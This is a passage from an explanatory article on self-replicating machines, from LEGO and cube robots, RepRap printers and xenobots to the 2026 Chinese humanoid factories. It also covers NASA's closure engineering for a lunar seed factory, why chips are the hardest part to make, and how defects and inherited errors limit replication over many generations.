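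Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built mobile robots from LEGO between 2001 and 2003. The group defined self-replication as a robot assembling an exact working copy of itself from "passive components". The definition does not specify where the components come from. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says these were apparently the first mobile self-replicating machines made of LEGO, but does not record how long a copy took or whether any copy built another. Almost twenty years later, Chirikjian said that the modules in robots of this type contain motors, microprocessors and sensors from large factories, and that a skilled worker puts each module together before the robot makes a simple "pick and place" movement.

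*Self-Reproducing Machines*, a short paper published in *Nature* in 2005, describes robots that Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University built from identical motorized cubes. Each cube was about ten centimetres across and split along a diagonal so that one half could swivel against the other. Electromagnets held neighbouring cubes together. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed supply points and stacked them into a second tower, which helped with the last stages of its own construction. The process took about two and a half minutes. People kept the supply points filled, and the robots drew their power from the table.

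The Cornell robots copied themselves without a person steering them, which Moses's machine could not do. The copy had the same body and program as the original, so in principle it could have made further copies. But the published demonstration covered only one copying, in which four finished cubes were supplied to make a four-cube robot. The copying time of two and a half minutes cannot usefully be compared with a bacterium's, which is about twenty minutes at best, because the bacterium builds its own proteins and the robot only stacks cubes. In general, a machine can copy itself faster when its surroundings supply more, so a replication time is meaningful only if one also knows what the surroundings supplied.

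The RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, develops 3D printers that make parts but do not assemble them. A RepRap lays down melted plastic in thin layers and can print its own brackets, gears and other plastic components, which make up roughly half its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, and assembles the new machine by hand. In 2008 a RepRap made the printed parts for a second machine, which soon printed a part for a third.

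Rhys Jones and colleagues estimated in 2011 that there were about 4,500 RepRaps after two and a half years. No other machine in this group has spread nearly as widely, and users improved its open design over time. But every copy needed a person who wanted a printer and had the patience to build one, so the population's growth reflected hobbyists' enthusiasm at least as much as the machine's ability. Under Chirikjian's rule of measuring against the most complicated part, printing a few more brackets would hardly raise a RepRap's score, because the microcontroller is still supplied ready-made.

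Xenobots have reproduced for more generations, but they are clumps of living cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, rather than machines of metal, silicon or plastic. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues put about a dozen of these clumps, each with some 3,000 cells, into a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the clumps swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. Piles that were large enough developed into new xenobots in about five days, growing the tiny beating hairs that xenobots use to swim. The researchers then moved the offspring to a new dish with fresh cells.

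Ordinary round xenobots managed at most two generations, because the offspring were smaller than their parents and soon too small to make piles of cells that would swim. A computer search over many body shapes suggested a C shape, which gathers cells better. When researchers cut the parents into this shape, the lineage reached four generations. The offspring were still round, so they did not inherit the improvement. The xenobots also contributed very little to their offspring beyond pushing cells together. The frog cells could already stick together, grow hairs and run on their own stores of energy, and each contained a complete frog genome.

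In a 2025 project at Columbia University, Philippe Wyder and colleagues in Hod Lipson's group described what they called robot metabolism, which is easily mistaken for self-replication. Lipson had also worked on the Cornell cubes. The basic part is a bar that can lengthen and shorten and has magnetic connectors at its ends. Loose bars join into flat shapes, which can fold into three-dimensional robots. One such robot, a four-sided pyramid, attached an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which let it travel downhill about two-thirds faster.

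These robots grow, replace broken parts and take parts from other robots, but they have produced no generations of copies, and the researchers did not claim that the robots copy themselves. The parts they take in are also already advanced, since every bar has its own motor, battery and electronics. The work is more relevant to repair and recycling than to self-replication.

None of these machines makes a motor or a chip, and none starts from raw materials. Taylor and Dorin, writing in *More Recent Developments* before the xenobot and Columbia experiments, thought physical replicators needed much more research before they evolved significantly, because they copied themselves too slowly and in overly specialized surroundings. Most robots built since Penrose's blocks were meant to make exact copies in any case.

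### The "robots building robots" factories

In September 2026 two Chinese companies opened production lines for humanoid robots, and news reports described both with some version of the phrase "robots building robots". These are commercial factories, so their products, unlike a laboratory demonstration, have to work well enough to sell. Neither line is an attempt at self-replication, though the phrase can suggest that.

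UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, started production in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the 14,000-square-metre plant makes two series of industrial robots, the Walker S, which walks on two legs, and the wheeled Cruzr. The company says the plant can make more than 10,000 robots a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 208 eight-hour shifts.

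Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a Turkish newspaper report, states that both figures are design targets and do not mean that UBTECH will keep up this pace all year. According to Gasgoo, UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened. At ten minutes each, the new line could make that many in about nineteen shifts, so demand may limit production more than the line's capacity does. UBTECH's total of 16,123 humanoids in the same six months consists mostly of smaller models.

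There is little evidence of actual production. UBTECH told the Korean correspondent 최 that in late September it had shipped the first of its fourth-generation industrial humanoids from a plant with a planned capacity of 10,000 a year (*화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크*). The article does not clearly identify the plant, which may be the one in Liuzhou. One shipped robot shows that the production line works, but not how many robots it makes a year.

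The division of labour inside the plant is clearer. Global Times' *Robots building robots* relays the company's own statement, and the other two reports add what people do there.

| Task in Liuzhou | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Stacking and unstacking goods, loading, carrying materials | Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots, working with human operators |
| Final and precision assembly | Robot arms, lifting aids, rotating worktables, special-purpose automation and human workers |
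| Transport between assembly, testing and storage | Automated vehicles and driverless forklifts |
| Scheduling, distribution of materials, tracking of parts | A software system developed with Siemens |
| Testing each finished robot for more than four hours | Undisclosed how much of this people do |
| Supplying components | China's supply chain; the shares made inside and outside UBTECH are undisclosed |

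The plant makes Cruzr robots, and Cruzr robots carry some of the materials used there to make more of them. It is unclear whether the robots working in the plant were built on the same line. Production would continue without them, since forklifts and people could carry the crates, but much of the precision assembly would stop without the human workers. Sözcü notes that no humanoid in the plant assembles another from start to finish.

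It may take some time before humanoids replace many of these workers. A guide at UBTECH's showroom told 최 that the Walker S2 is about 30 to 40 per cent as efficient as a person, and expected it to come close to human productivity in three to five years. The company has little reason to understate the robot's efficiency to visitors, so the current figure is probably not too low, but the forecast is a salesperson's hope. Slow robots can still pay for themselves if they work longer hours. However, a robot's efficiency in moving boxes may not carry over to fitting a cable into a joint.

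Supplying the parts is a greater obstacle to closure than assembling them. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the parts that Chinese suppliers can provide. UBTECH has its own technology for the joint drives, but the reports do not say who makes them. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of the company, told Global Times that without the Chinese supply chain, it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components and keep the company's cost advantage. In Zuse's terms, the Rahmen of the Liuzhou plant includes a large part of Chinese industry.

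XPeng, an electric car maker in Guangzhou, launched its production line for a humanoid robot named IRON on 8 September. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) describes a robot coming out of automated final assembly and walking off the line. XPeng says that more than 80 per cent of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated. That figure depends on what the company counts as a core process, which Xinhua does not explain. People presumably do the rest, though Xinhua does not say so.

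The automation also consists of production equipment, and there is no sign that IRON robots take part. An automated line that makes humanoids is no closer to self-replication than one that makes cars, unless the humanoids go on to build production lines. Business Today's *Forget car factories* nevertheless calls the site a factory "where robots make robots". XPeng plans to use the first IRONs in its own shops and industrial parks to greet customers, present vehicles, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items.

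Mass production has already slipped by a few weeks. In September the company expected it by the end of 2026, but on 25 November XPENG (2026) announced that it would begin in January 2027. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) puts the launch outside the company in the second quarter of that year. The September ceremony therefore showed one robot leaving a line, and by late November there was still no mass production to measure. BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) adds that XPeng had by then gone through nine generations of robots without selling one. Engineers designed each generation, and no robot in one generation built the next.

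XPeng's release shows some of what copying IRON would involve. The robot has 76 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), more than 1,500 touch-sensing points and three Turing AI chips that XPeng designed. XPeng does not say which of these components it makes and which it buys, or who manufactures the chips. Making the chips requires a chip plant, and no IRON can build either the chips or the plant.

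## What would a factory need in order to make all its own parts?

A robot like IRON cannot make its own chips, but a factory could, if it had the machines that make chips, the machines that make those machines, and so on. Engineers call the search for such a set of machines closure engineering. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes the basic method. A designer lists every part of the factory and checks whether the factory has a machine that makes it. If not, the designer adds one and puts its parts on the list too. The designer goes through the list repeatedly until a complete pass adds nothing, at which point the list is closed.

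### How the list grows and closes

Suppose a workshop receives metal bars and sheets, clay, sand and varnish, and has to make an electric motor from them. The motor's coils need copper wire. A machine makes the wire by pulling a copper rod through a tapered hole in a hard plate, called a drawing die, so that the rod becomes longer and thinner. The workshop therefore needs a die, a machine to pull the rod, and a tool to bore the hole in the die.

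| Pass | What the designer has to add | Items on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Motor | 1 |
| 1 | Wire, iron core, shaft, insulation | 5 |
| 2 | Drawing bench and die for the wire, press for the core, lathe for the shaft, oven to bake the insulation | 10 |
| 3 | Machine frame, drill to bore the die, cutting tool for the lathe, firebricks and heating coil for the oven | 15 |
| 4 | Mould for casting the frame, grinding wheel for the cutting tool | 17 |
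| 5 | Nothing, since the oven can bake both the mould and the grinding wheel | 17 |

A real list would be far longer, because this one leaves out screws, lubricants, measuring instruments and whatever controls the machines. The list stops growing because later machines use items already on it. For instance, the bench, the press, the lathe and the drill all run on motors, which are already listed.

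Freitas and Gilbreath give a rule for whether the list of parts a factory must make ever ends. If making each part requires, on average, at least one new part, the list never ends, but if it requires fewer than one, it does. With a constant average of r new parts per part, a factory that starts with n parts grows to n ÷ (1 − r). A factory of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if r is 0.5, and to 10,000 if r is 0.9.

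In practice, the average changes from pass to pass. For the motor, it is 4 on the first pass and 1.25 on the second, but only 0.4 on the fourth. A list that grows quickly at first may therefore still close, and designers can help it close by using the same few motors, screws and frames everywhere.

The NASA report also relays an argument from Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro that the list must eventually stop growing. All existing machines are made from a finite number of kinds of part. Since one operation can make several kinds, there are fewer necessary operations than kinds of part, and even fewer machines can perform those operations. This seems right, but like the example of existing industry, it doesn't show how small the set of machines could be, and the report acknowledges that nobody knew.

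Quantity and speed can also lengthen the list. Suppose each copy of a factory needs 50 kilometres of wire, and a die wears out after 20 kilometres. The factory then has to make three dies per copy. If the bench draws 10 metres an hour, the wire takes 5,000 hours, or about seven months, which is too slow for a factory that is supposed to copy itself in three. The designer can allow more time, change the design, or add two more benches, but the extra benches need motors, and the motors need more wire.

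The NASA procedure makes 33 checks on every pass, testing ability, quantity and speed for each of eleven functions. These include mining, transport, inspection, storage, repair and power as well as making parts. Once the design passes every check, a second round removes machines that the factory doesn't need. The NASA team found the procedure cumbersome. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the work to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains. Correcting "nine" to "eleven" in such a sentence adds two e's, which makes the count of e's wrong.

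### NASA's lunar seed factory

Robert Frosch, who ran NASA in 1980, had publicly supported self-replicating machinery. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the organisers of the summer study still meant to avoid the subject as too controversial, until Frosch arrived in the third week and insisted that someone address it. Four participants then formed their own team. One of their designs was a seed factory, the first set of equipment from which a larger industry would grow. It would have a mass of 100 tonnes and unfold on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across.

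| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Let the mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt lunar soil with sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and put the waste back in the pit | 4.4 |
| Chemical sector | Extracts the elements and makes the process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication sector | Casts and machines parts, and makes electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
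| Assembly sector | Fits parts together, inspects, stores and repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity from a roof of solar cells | 22 |

The seed's total mass is estimated at 63 to 146 tonnes, and its power demand at 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The low mass total is too low, because the same estimates put electronics at 3 tonnes, more than the low estimate for the entire fabrication sector. The study's other main design, a factory that builds complete duplicates of itself on neighbouring sites, might need power in the gigawatt range, hundreds of times as much as the seed.

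The seed takes a year to unpack and can then make 100 tonnes of its own components in each working year. In the team's growth table, one working year takes up two calendar years, presumably because the Sun is below the lunar horizon half the time. The team did not derive the mass or the replication time from its analysis. It chose 100 tonnes because about four Apollo landings could have delivered that mass, Frosch and others had already used the figure in public, and some of the equipment would not work if it were much smaller. A plant for extracting elements with acid, for example, needs to weigh at least a tonne, and the seed has two of 1.25 tonnes each. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

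The team calculated closure most carefully for chemical elements. It asked how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain enough of each element for one kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that a plant could recover 93 per cent of each element. If copper made up 1 per cent of the machinery, the factory would need about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram it built. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil, so the same amount of it would require only about 160 grams of soil. This is a good reason to make wire from aluminium, as the lunar factory does, although aluminium wire has to be thicker than copper wire to carry the same current. The factory insulates the wire with spun basalt.

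The same load of soil can yield all the elements in turn, so the hardest one to obtain determines how much soil is needed. The team compared three possible compositions for the machinery.

| Composition of the machinery | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of machinery (kg) | Soil for a 100-tonne copy (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as US industrial consumption | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
| Simplified mix of the non-fuel minerals people use | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
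| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

With any of these mixes, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its material from between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The rest requires ten to a thousand times as much soil, so a design that avoids rare elements would need far less digging.

This result is useful, but it concerns atoms rather than parts. Even if the soil contains enough iron for a ball bearing, the factory still needs a way to make the bearing round. The team wanted the factory to make all its own parts, but did not demonstrate that it could with a complete list of parts and the machines that make them.

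To find out whether a real system could make all its own parts, the team proposed four phases of work on Earth. In the first, a robot would build a copy of itself from supplied subassemblies, and the copy would have to build another, which the team called the fertility test. In the second, the robot would also make other products. In the third, it would work from bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth, from ore and soil. The Cornell cubes completed the first half of the first phase by building a copy of themselves from supplied subassemblies. RepRap printers make some of their parts from feedstock, as the third phase requires, but not their motors or electronics.

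NASA did not fund any of this work after Frosch left in 1981. The engineer George Friedman later recalled hearing at meetings with senior roboticists that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long to research, and was unnecessary for the missions they had in mind. The last point was probably fair, since a planetary probe does not need a factory.

### Where the figure of 90 to 96 per cent comes from

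The early estimate of 90 to 96 per cent closure was for production in space without replication. Freitas and Gilbreath attribute it to three studies from 1979 and 1980, by Bock, by Miller and Smith, and by Gerard O'Neill and colleagues. One of Friedman's examples is making solar cells on the Moon. A plant could get 96 per cent of the material for that work locally and still be unable to make any of its own furnaces.

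This figure is separate from the NASA team's result that a factory can obtain over 90 per cent of its material from a modest amount of soil. The team suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper than making it. Those percentages refer to the mass of chemical elements, and neither figure measures what share of its machines a factory can build.

Even a small imported share adds up when the factory multiplies. At 95 per cent closure by mass, each 100-tonne copy needs 5 tonnes from Earth, so a thousand copies need 5,000 tonnes, fifty times the mass of the original seed.

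### Why microchips are the hardest case

Silicon is plentiful on the Moon, where it makes up about a fifth of the soil. Boron, one of the elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts, is rare there at about 5 parts per million, but a chip needs only traces of it. Chips are hard to make because they require great purity and precision. Chipmakers typically start with silicon that is at least 99.9999999 per cent pure. They coat a thin slice of it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch or treat the exposed areas, and repeat this for many layers. Each layer has to line up with the ones below, and a speck of dust can ruin a circuit.

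The projection step, lithography, needs the most specialised equipment. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML has been their only commercial supplier. One of these machines weighs more than the whole NASA seed. A lunar factory could manage with much older and coarser chips, which need simpler equipment. But even an old lithography machine needs precise lenses, a stage that moves in tiny steps, and very pure chemicals. Most of these have no other use in the factory, so the list of parts it must make keeps growing.

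A chip plant itself contains chips, but the first plant can arrive with them already installed and then make the chips for the second.

Friedman argues that the mass of the equipment makes chips a poor product for a self-replicating system, at least at first. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the mass ratio of equipment to chip as about 35,000 to one. It also calculates that a machine making one chip a minute could produce its own mass in chips in 35,000 minutes, or about 24 days.

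That can only be right if a single chip weighs several ounces, as much as all the chips in the machine together. A 3.5-tonne machine containing 100 grams of chips has the ratio of 35,000 between its total mass and the mass of its chips. If each chip weighs one gram, the machine has to make 3.5 million chips to match its own mass, which takes nearly seven years at one chip a minute.

Neither number addresses Friedman's point, however, because the machine's successor needs only 100 grams of chips, not 3.5 tonnes. The machine can make those 100 grams in under two hours. The slow part is building another 3.5 tonnes of precise equipment, and making chips faster doesn't speed that up.

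How much the chip plant's mass matters depends on how fast the factory can build equipment. One estimate for the NASA seed allows 3 tonnes for electronics, while *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, citing an appendix to the same report, gives 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts for the chip plant. A factory that makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year could build either in less than a month. If a realistic plant weighed 1,000 tonnes, the same factory would need ten years to build it. Both NASA figures look optimistic for a plant meant to work without outside suppliers.

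Still, the variety of parts seems to be the more basic obstacle, because it determines whether a factory can make all its own parts. A factory that can cast iron can make a very heavy press frame if it has enough time, since a heavier frame needs more of the same material and the same process. But it cannot make a lens, however long it takes, if it cannot make glass. Mass determines how quickly the factory can copy itself once it can make every part on its list. Variety and mass are connected, since each additional process requires more equipment, but a designer who reduces only the mass may be left with an equally long list.

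### Bringing the chips from Earth

The simplest solution is to bring in the chips from outside. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, describe a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that mines asteroids and builds about 70 per cent of its own mass. Of the 70 kilograms in their breakdown, it makes 47 and brings 23 from Earth. It makes brackets, antennas, structural supports and the mechanical parts of its printer and mining equipment. It brings spare computers, sensors, solar cells, wiring and lasers.

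The printer weighs 5 kilograms and uses 50 watts. It prints with a paste of metal powder and an organic binder, and heat then burns off the binder and fuses the metal. A printer that melts metal powder with a laser would make stronger parts, but it weighs over 100 kilograms, uses about a kilowatt, and would be much harder to copy. The probe is deliberately simple so that it can copy itself with a simple tool.

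Borgue and Hein calculate that at 70 per cent replication, launching this probe becomes cheaper than launching ordinary ones after about 17 copies. At 75 per cent it takes 7 copies, and at 90 per cent only 4. But their ordinary probe, which carries no mining or printing equipment, weighs 25 kilograms, so a copy that needs 23 kilograms of imported parts saves only 2 kilograms of launch mass. With these rounded masses, the break-even point comes after about 23 copies rather than 17. A difference of a kilogram or so therefore changes the result a lot. To make 17 copies, the first probe would also have to carry nearly 400 kilograms of parts, several times its own mass. The comparison leaves out development costs, which would probably be higher for a probe that has to run a mine.

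The design exists only on paper, and Borgue and Hein say they gave less detail about the replication process so they could concentrate on the technologies. Space agencies have tested some related technologies. Japan's Hayabusa 2 collected material from an asteroid, and a printer on the International Space Station has made plastic parts since 2016. In 2020, Borgue and Hein expected that such a probe could fly within ten years. They also considered the AI of the time too weak to run a large mining and manufacturing operation, but that judgement soon became dated. Better AI would help with control, but the probe would still need heavy, complicated printers to make its own solar cells and electronics.

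### Starting with crude machines

Importing chips works for a few dozen probes. But NASA engineers Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that for an industry that keeps doubling, even tiny chips eventually become too expensive to launch. They propose landing a small set of machines that cannot replicate and using it to build progressively more capable ones. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, eight 3D printers and three assembly robots, which people operate from Earth.

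This equipment makes a second generation of machines that is worse than the first, because poor alloys mean the new machines have to be two and a half times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations make better materials and gradually take over making the electronics.

| Generation | New abilities on the Moon | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
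| 2 | The same, with larger output but cruder equipment | Boxes of finished electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, simple resistors and capacitors | Boxes of finished electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards and larger chemical plants | Chips; the Moon makes 90% of its electronics |
| 4 | Lithography machines | Chips; the Moon makes 95% |
| 5 | Chips | The last 1% |
| 6 | Everything | None |

In the plan, each generation of machines builds a better one, and different plants can specialise and trade, as industries on Earth do. One lithography site could supply the entire Moon. Because no machine has to copy itself, Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator", although an industry that makes everything it needs would satisfy the first claim about self-replicating machines in the relevant sense.

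The often quoted 12 tonnes is the total mass landed over about 20 years in the slower of two cases, in which the machines spend only half their time making more machines. That case ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The faster case needs 41 tonnes from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

These numbers come from a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time, and they depend heavily on a few assumptions. In the spreadsheet, the printers make half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial ones at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, each generation could take ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which should be much faster. Sunlight matters even more, because growth falls by more than a factor of ten if the solar cells work 40 per cent of the time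 instead of 70.

Generation 3 has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, over ten times the mass of the first landed set, so that generation 4 can have dust-free laboratories for making chips and other electronics. The spreadsheet includes this equipment, but it doesn't list the parts of a lithography machine or show which lunar machine makes each of them. Metzger and colleagues expect that after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Nearly all of the plan depends on this expectation, which isn't very reassuring, because people on Earth find these machines extremely hard to build and rely on a long chain of suppliers.

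Engineers have tested some of the equipment for the early generations. In 2008 and 2010, teams on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil, and others have tested excavators and pavers in the field. The results give some support to the first step but have little bearing on generations 4 to 6, which determine whether the factory can make all its own parts.

### Using a few common minerals

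Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, approaches closure through chemistry. To identify the traces that alien replicators might have left near us, he works out what such machines would mine and discard. His three rules for achieving closure are to waste as little as possible, use few materials and components, and use few manufacturing processes. Removing a material from the design also removes the need for equipment to mine and refine it.

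The same substances then have to do several jobs. In one of Ellery's examples, hydrochloric acid breaks down a common mineral into clay and calcium chloride, among other products. The clay goes into drilling mud, and the calcium chloride serves as the electrolyte for extracting metals with electricity. Surplus calcium chloride can react with water to give back the acid. Another reaction turns feldspar into the clay for porcelain, which can replace plastic as electrical insulation. Carbon monoxide separates nickel, iron and cobalt by turning each into a gas under different conditions. Each gas then breaks down into pure metal and carbon monoxide, which can be reused.

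The chemistry is plausible, and it shows how a factory might avoid importing most of its reagents, but it makes some of the equipment harder to build. Ellery's reaction for recovering the acid runs at 380 to 500°C and 230 to 580 times atmospheric pressure. The factory therefore also has to make a vessel, with valves and seals, that withstands the heat, pressure and acid. Even if it used fewer minerals, it would still need a chip plant.

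Ellery also gives a reason to doubt Borgue and Hein's choice of asteroids. The useful materials are spread over different asteroids in different orbits, and machinery is hard to operate in almost no gravity. Borgue and Hein's printer has the first problem, since it takes its metal from one type of asteroid and its binder from another. Ellery would build on the Moon, where gravity helps to move material around. Borgue and Hein rejected large moons and planets because landing and taking off again takes so much propellant. Both points are reasonable, since the Moon suits a factory that stays in place and asteroids suit a small probe that has to keep moving.

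A factory might also do without some electronics. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes using primitive mechanical control to turn an asteroid into a habitat, because it is easier to manufacture than semiconductors. Cams and gears can guide a machine through a fixed sequence of movements, but they are much less help to a robot that has to recognise a cracked casting. The factory would probably still need some computers, though perhaps not in every machine.

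### Building with molecules

The most radical proposal is to make everything from individual atoms or small molecules. A machine that could place them precisely could build glass, wire and chips with the same arm instead of separate equipment. The usual example is the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a molecular arm with fifty parts and about 4 million atoms. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the arm could process its own mass in about four seconds at a rate of a million atoms a second.

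If such an arm worked, it would remove much of Friedman's mass problem and a good deal of the variety. But the four-second figure follows from an assumed speed that no experiment supports. The calculation also covers only the arm. A working system would have to supply it with the right molecules, keep stray ones away, provide power and control where it puts each atom. One proposal is to broadcast instructions from an outside computer, which keeps the arm simple but means that something else has to make the computer.

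## Could replication continue for many generations?

A factory that could make every part on its list, chips included, might still die out. Its copies would have to work, and then make working copies of their own. The reproduction number measures whether they manage it. It is the average number of working copies a machine makes before it fails:

reproduction number = copies attempted in a lifetime × share of them that work

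Epidemiologists use the same idea when they estimate how many people one patient infects. A population of machines will fade, as an epidemic does, if the average number of copies per machine stays below one.

### Defects, inspection and repair

Suppose a machine attempts 10 copies in its lifetime. Each copy has 10,000 essential parts and fails if any one of them is defective. Nothing inspects the parts or repairs the copies. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a defect, the chance that a copy works is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 per cent. The machine then makes about 3.7 working copies on average, so the population grows.

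At a defect rate of 1 in 3,000, only about 3.6 per cent of copies work and the reproduction number is about 0.36. A thousand such machines leave about 360 successors, then 130, then 45. After seven generations, the expected number is below one.

| Defect rate per part | Average defects per copy | Copies that work | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1 in 4,300 | 2.3 | 10% | 1.0 |
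| 1 in 3,000 | 3.3 | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| 1 in 3,000, but inspection removes 90% of bad parts | 0.33 | 72% | 7.2 |

With 10 attempts, the population breaks even at about 2.3 defects per copy, which is the natural logarithm of 10. With 100 attempts, it would break even at 4.6, so ten times as many attempts make up for only twice as many defects. More complicated machines also need more reliable parts. With 10 attempts, a machine with 100,000 essential parts needs a defect rate of 1 in 43,000 to break even. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a similar limit for replicating molecules in 1971, finding that longer molecules require lower error rates.

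Inspection makes a large difference because it directly reduces the defect rate. If the machine tests each part before fitting it and replaces 90 per cent of the bad ones, the shrinking population in the third row becomes the growing one in the fourth. Catching just under a third of the bad parts would be enough to keep the population from shrinking. The testing equipment also has to be copied, but even if it added 2,000 essential parts, the reproduction number would be about 6.7. A faulty gauge is a greater danger, because it could let through thousands of bad parts in a row.

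Repair applies to copies that have already failed. At a defect rate of 1 in 10,000, a failed copy contains only about 1.6 bad parts on average, and scrapping it would waste more than 9,900 good ones. The hard part is finding the fault, because a designer can write a test for a cracked gear but not for every fault that might occur on a site nobody has visited. *The Next Evolution* makes the more general point that designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet, and that roboticists have found it easier to build machines that learn and adapt.

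Repair also competes with copying, since both use up new parts. Suppose the machine has 10,000 parts and can make 5,500 a year.

| Average life of a part | Parts needed each year for its own repair | Parts left for copying | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 500 | 5,000 | 2 years |
| 4 years | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 5,000 | 500 | 20 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 | None | The machine wears out faster than it can repair itself |

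Wear reduces the number of copies a machine can attempt, even if every copy works. Some parts also deteriorate while a machine is idle, as rubber hardens and metal corrodes. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether any material could survive more than 10,000 years of travel between stars. Keeping a probe working for that long is much harder than keeping a factory running, because a probe in transit may have no raw materials for replacement parts.

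A reproduction number above one does not guarantee survival. If each machine makes 10 attempts to copy itself, each with a 12 per cent chance of success, the reproduction number is 1.2, but a line founded by a single machine still dies out about two times in three, usually within the first few generations. Variation between generations can also cause decline. If the number alternates between 3 and 0.2, its average is 1.6, but the population shrinks by 40 per cent every two generations, because 3 × 0.2 is 0.6. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that self-replicating space probes might be about as unlikely to spread widely as a biological species. This seems reasonable for a few isolated probes, but less so for thousands of factories on different sites that can exchange spare parts.

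### Errors that pass from parent to copy

Some errors, such as a loose screw, are not passed on to the next copy. Inherited errors are more dangerous because they can build up until every machine in the line fails. A machine can pass on errors in its instructions, such as a wrong measurement in a drawing, and errors in its tools, such as a bent guide rail that gives the next machine a bent rail too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, proposes coding theory for errors in the instructions, and measurement, feedback and testing for errors in the hardware.

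The instructions are the easier case. Suppose they fill a billion bits, and copying gets one bit in a million wrong. Each new file would contain about 1,000 errors. But if the machine makes three copies and takes the majority at every position, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two copies have an error in the same place. This happens to about three bits in a trillion, or one error in the whole file about every 330 generations. Standard error-correcting codes prevent errors more effectively with less storage, and the parent can check the file again before it starts the offspring.

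Such codes also make evolution by inherited variation less likely. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for a self-replicating machine on the Moon, uses them for that reason. However, they protect only what the file contains, so any mistake in the original drawing is copied too.

Hardware errors can build up even when the file is perfect. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) compares a replicating probe with a cell, whose ribosomes make all its proteins. Machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a probe might reach its target star and then fail to reproduce, "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. A simple formula shows when this would happen:

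tool error in the copy = share passed on × tool error in the parent + new error

Suppose each generation adds a new error of 1 micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, always in the same direction. If half the parent's error passes on, the total settles at 2 micrometres. If nine-tenths passes on, it settles at 10. If all of it passes on, the total keeps growing and reaches 100 micrometres after 100 generations, which is about the thickness of a sheet of paper and would ruin a precise bearing. A lineage can therefore tolerate some inaccuracy in its tools as long as each generation removes part of the error it inherits.

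Machinists have long known how to remove almost all of this copying error. To make a flat plate without another flat plate to copy, they take three rough ones, A, B and C. They coat one with dye, rub it against another, and scrape away the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates alone could end up fitting each other with one bulging and the other hollow. But if A bulges, both B and C have to be hollow to fit it, and then B and C do not fit each other. Once every pair fits, all three plates are flat, provided the machinist has also turned the plates between rubs, since some twisted surfaces would otherwise fit too.

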